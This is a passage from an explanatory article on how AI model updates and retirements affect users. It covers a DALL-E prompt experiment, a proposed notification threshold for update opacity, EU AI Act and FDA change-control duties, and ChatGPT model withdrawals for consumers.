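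About half the gain (0.0084) came from the model and half (0.0079) from the way people had adapted to it. The longer prompts gave no significant benefit on DALL-E 2, so advice written for a new version may be useless after a rollback.

A third group used DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts without telling them. This removed 58% of the gain, because GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning when the participant wanted an exact copy. OpenAI now offers a tool that adapts a customer's software to a newer model. Today's tools are far more capable than GPT-4 was during the experiment in December 2023, but an owner who uses one should still read its changes.

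Each person in the experiment used only one model, for less than half an hour, so the results don't show how quickly somebody with a year of habits would adjust to a new one. The method of separating the two effects works for any system, though. Suppose the old version passes 47 of the shop's 50 test emails, and the new version passes 41 with the old instructions and 48 once the owner has revised them. Changing the version lost six emails, and revising the instructions gained seven. An owner who tested the new version only with the old instructions would have rejected a version that may be slightly better.

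Checking routines also need to change. Because of negative flips (cases the system used to get right and now gets wrong), an employee who reads every email about refunds for damaged goods but skims those about late parcels may now be focusing on the wrong emails. The owner should rebuild the routine from the new test results and tell any employee who relies on it.

### Who has to tell whom

A user can adjust much faster if the provider explains what has changed. Without an explanation, the user can't tell why the same input now gives a different output, a condition called update opacity. According to *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026), the provider may never have recorded the information, it may be in technical documents the user can't find, or the user may find it but lack the time or training to understand it.

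Announcing every update wouldn't solve the problem, because people would stop reading the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. The provider measures several aspects of the system when it goes into service and again after each update, and must tell users when

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here m(t₀) is the original set of measurements, m(tᵢ) is the set after update i, Δ is the distance between them and ε is the threshold. The distance can simply be the sum of the differences. The refund agent's measurements might look like this:

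| Measure | At the start | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Late-parcel claims settled alone | 90% | 94% | 0.04 |
| Gift-card claims settled alone | 75% | 30% | 0.45 |

The distance is 0.49, so with a threshold of 0.10 the owner would get a notice. If the provider measured only correct decisions, the distance would be zero and the owner would get no notice. The rule can therefore detect only changes in what the provider measures. It catches gradual change because it compares each update with the starting point. If each update moved one measure by 0.02 in the same direction, the sixth would trigger a notice. But every later update would also trigger one, however small, until someone reset the starting point.

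Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the idea with an imaginary system that advises emergency doctors whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. After eight months, the hospitals upgrade their scanners and the provider retrains the model. Its average accuracy rises slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Doctors have learnt when to trust the old model's advice and have no time to read a technical report. Under their proposal, a short banner on the doctors' screen would warn that advice for patients over 75 may differ, with details one tap away and full records for auditors. The hospital would also confirm receipt of the notice, so an investigator could later establish who knew about the change.

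The proposal leaves the measures and the threshold to be chosen case by case, and the paper reports no trial with doctors. A provider that picks its own threshold would also have an incentive to set it high.

The EU's AI Act deals with part of this by requiring a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". Ferrario and Hatherley explain that this means a change to the system's intended purpose, or one that the provider hadn't planned for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act. If a provider turned a hiring tool that advises recruiters into one that rejects applicants by itself, the tool would need a new assessment. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count if the provider described them in advance and the first assessment covered them.

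The US Food and Drug Administration uses a similar idea for medical software, called a predetermined change control plan. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, the maker states in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will make them while keeping the product safe and effective. It then monitors performance in real use. The shop owner could write a one-page version, with a rule that any new model can only make suggestions at first and gets its payment permission back after handling 598 old emails without an error.

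Under the AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it according to its instructions. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property, they must immediately tell the provider first and then the importer or distributor, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* sets out.

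Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that these duties will not apply to stand-alone systems until December 2027. The refund agent would probably stay outside them even then, so any right to a warning has to come from the shop's contract. The owner could ask the platform's maker to promise notice before it changes the model, instructions or tools, and to keep the old version available for 60 days afterwards.

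Reporting the change is worthwhile even when the law doesn't require it. The owner should remove customers' names from the saved examples and send them to the platform's maker, along with the date of the last clean test and a question about what changed after it. A precise report can lead to a quick fix, as it did when a user traced a fault in Codex to one release. The owner should also tell customers whose valid gift-card claims were refused, because they may not know the refusal was a mistake and only the shop can tell them.

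### What a private consumer is left without

People who use a chatbot at home have much less control over model changes than a business with API access. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, while API customers can use some versions until January 2027. It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, more than a year before the model's API shutdown date, and existing conversations automatically continued on newer models.

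Organisations that pay for ChatGPT can often keep using older models for longer. OpenAI let its business and education customers keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April 2026. Administrators of large workspaces can also switch on older models during a transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

People confuse the two sets of dates. In *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice*, a forum thread from June 2026, a user had relied on an August shutdown date and asked whether it applied only to the API. Another member replied that access might depend on the user's subscription.

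Protest has helped once, in August 2025, when OpenAI responded to complaints about GPT-5 by bringing back GPT-4o and several other models for paying customers (TechRadar, *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users*). GPT-4o then stayed available for about six months.

The AI Act's monitoring and suspension duties fall on "deployers", and SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* shows that this term excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2026, but the ones DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* describes cover the marking and labelling of AI-generated content, not updates to a chatbot.

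A private user can still keep a small test set. Asking ten questions with known answers in a new conversation each month takes a few minutes and would reveal a large change. Someone who depends on a particular model can also pay for API access and choose a fixed version, though they would then have to track its retirement date themselves.
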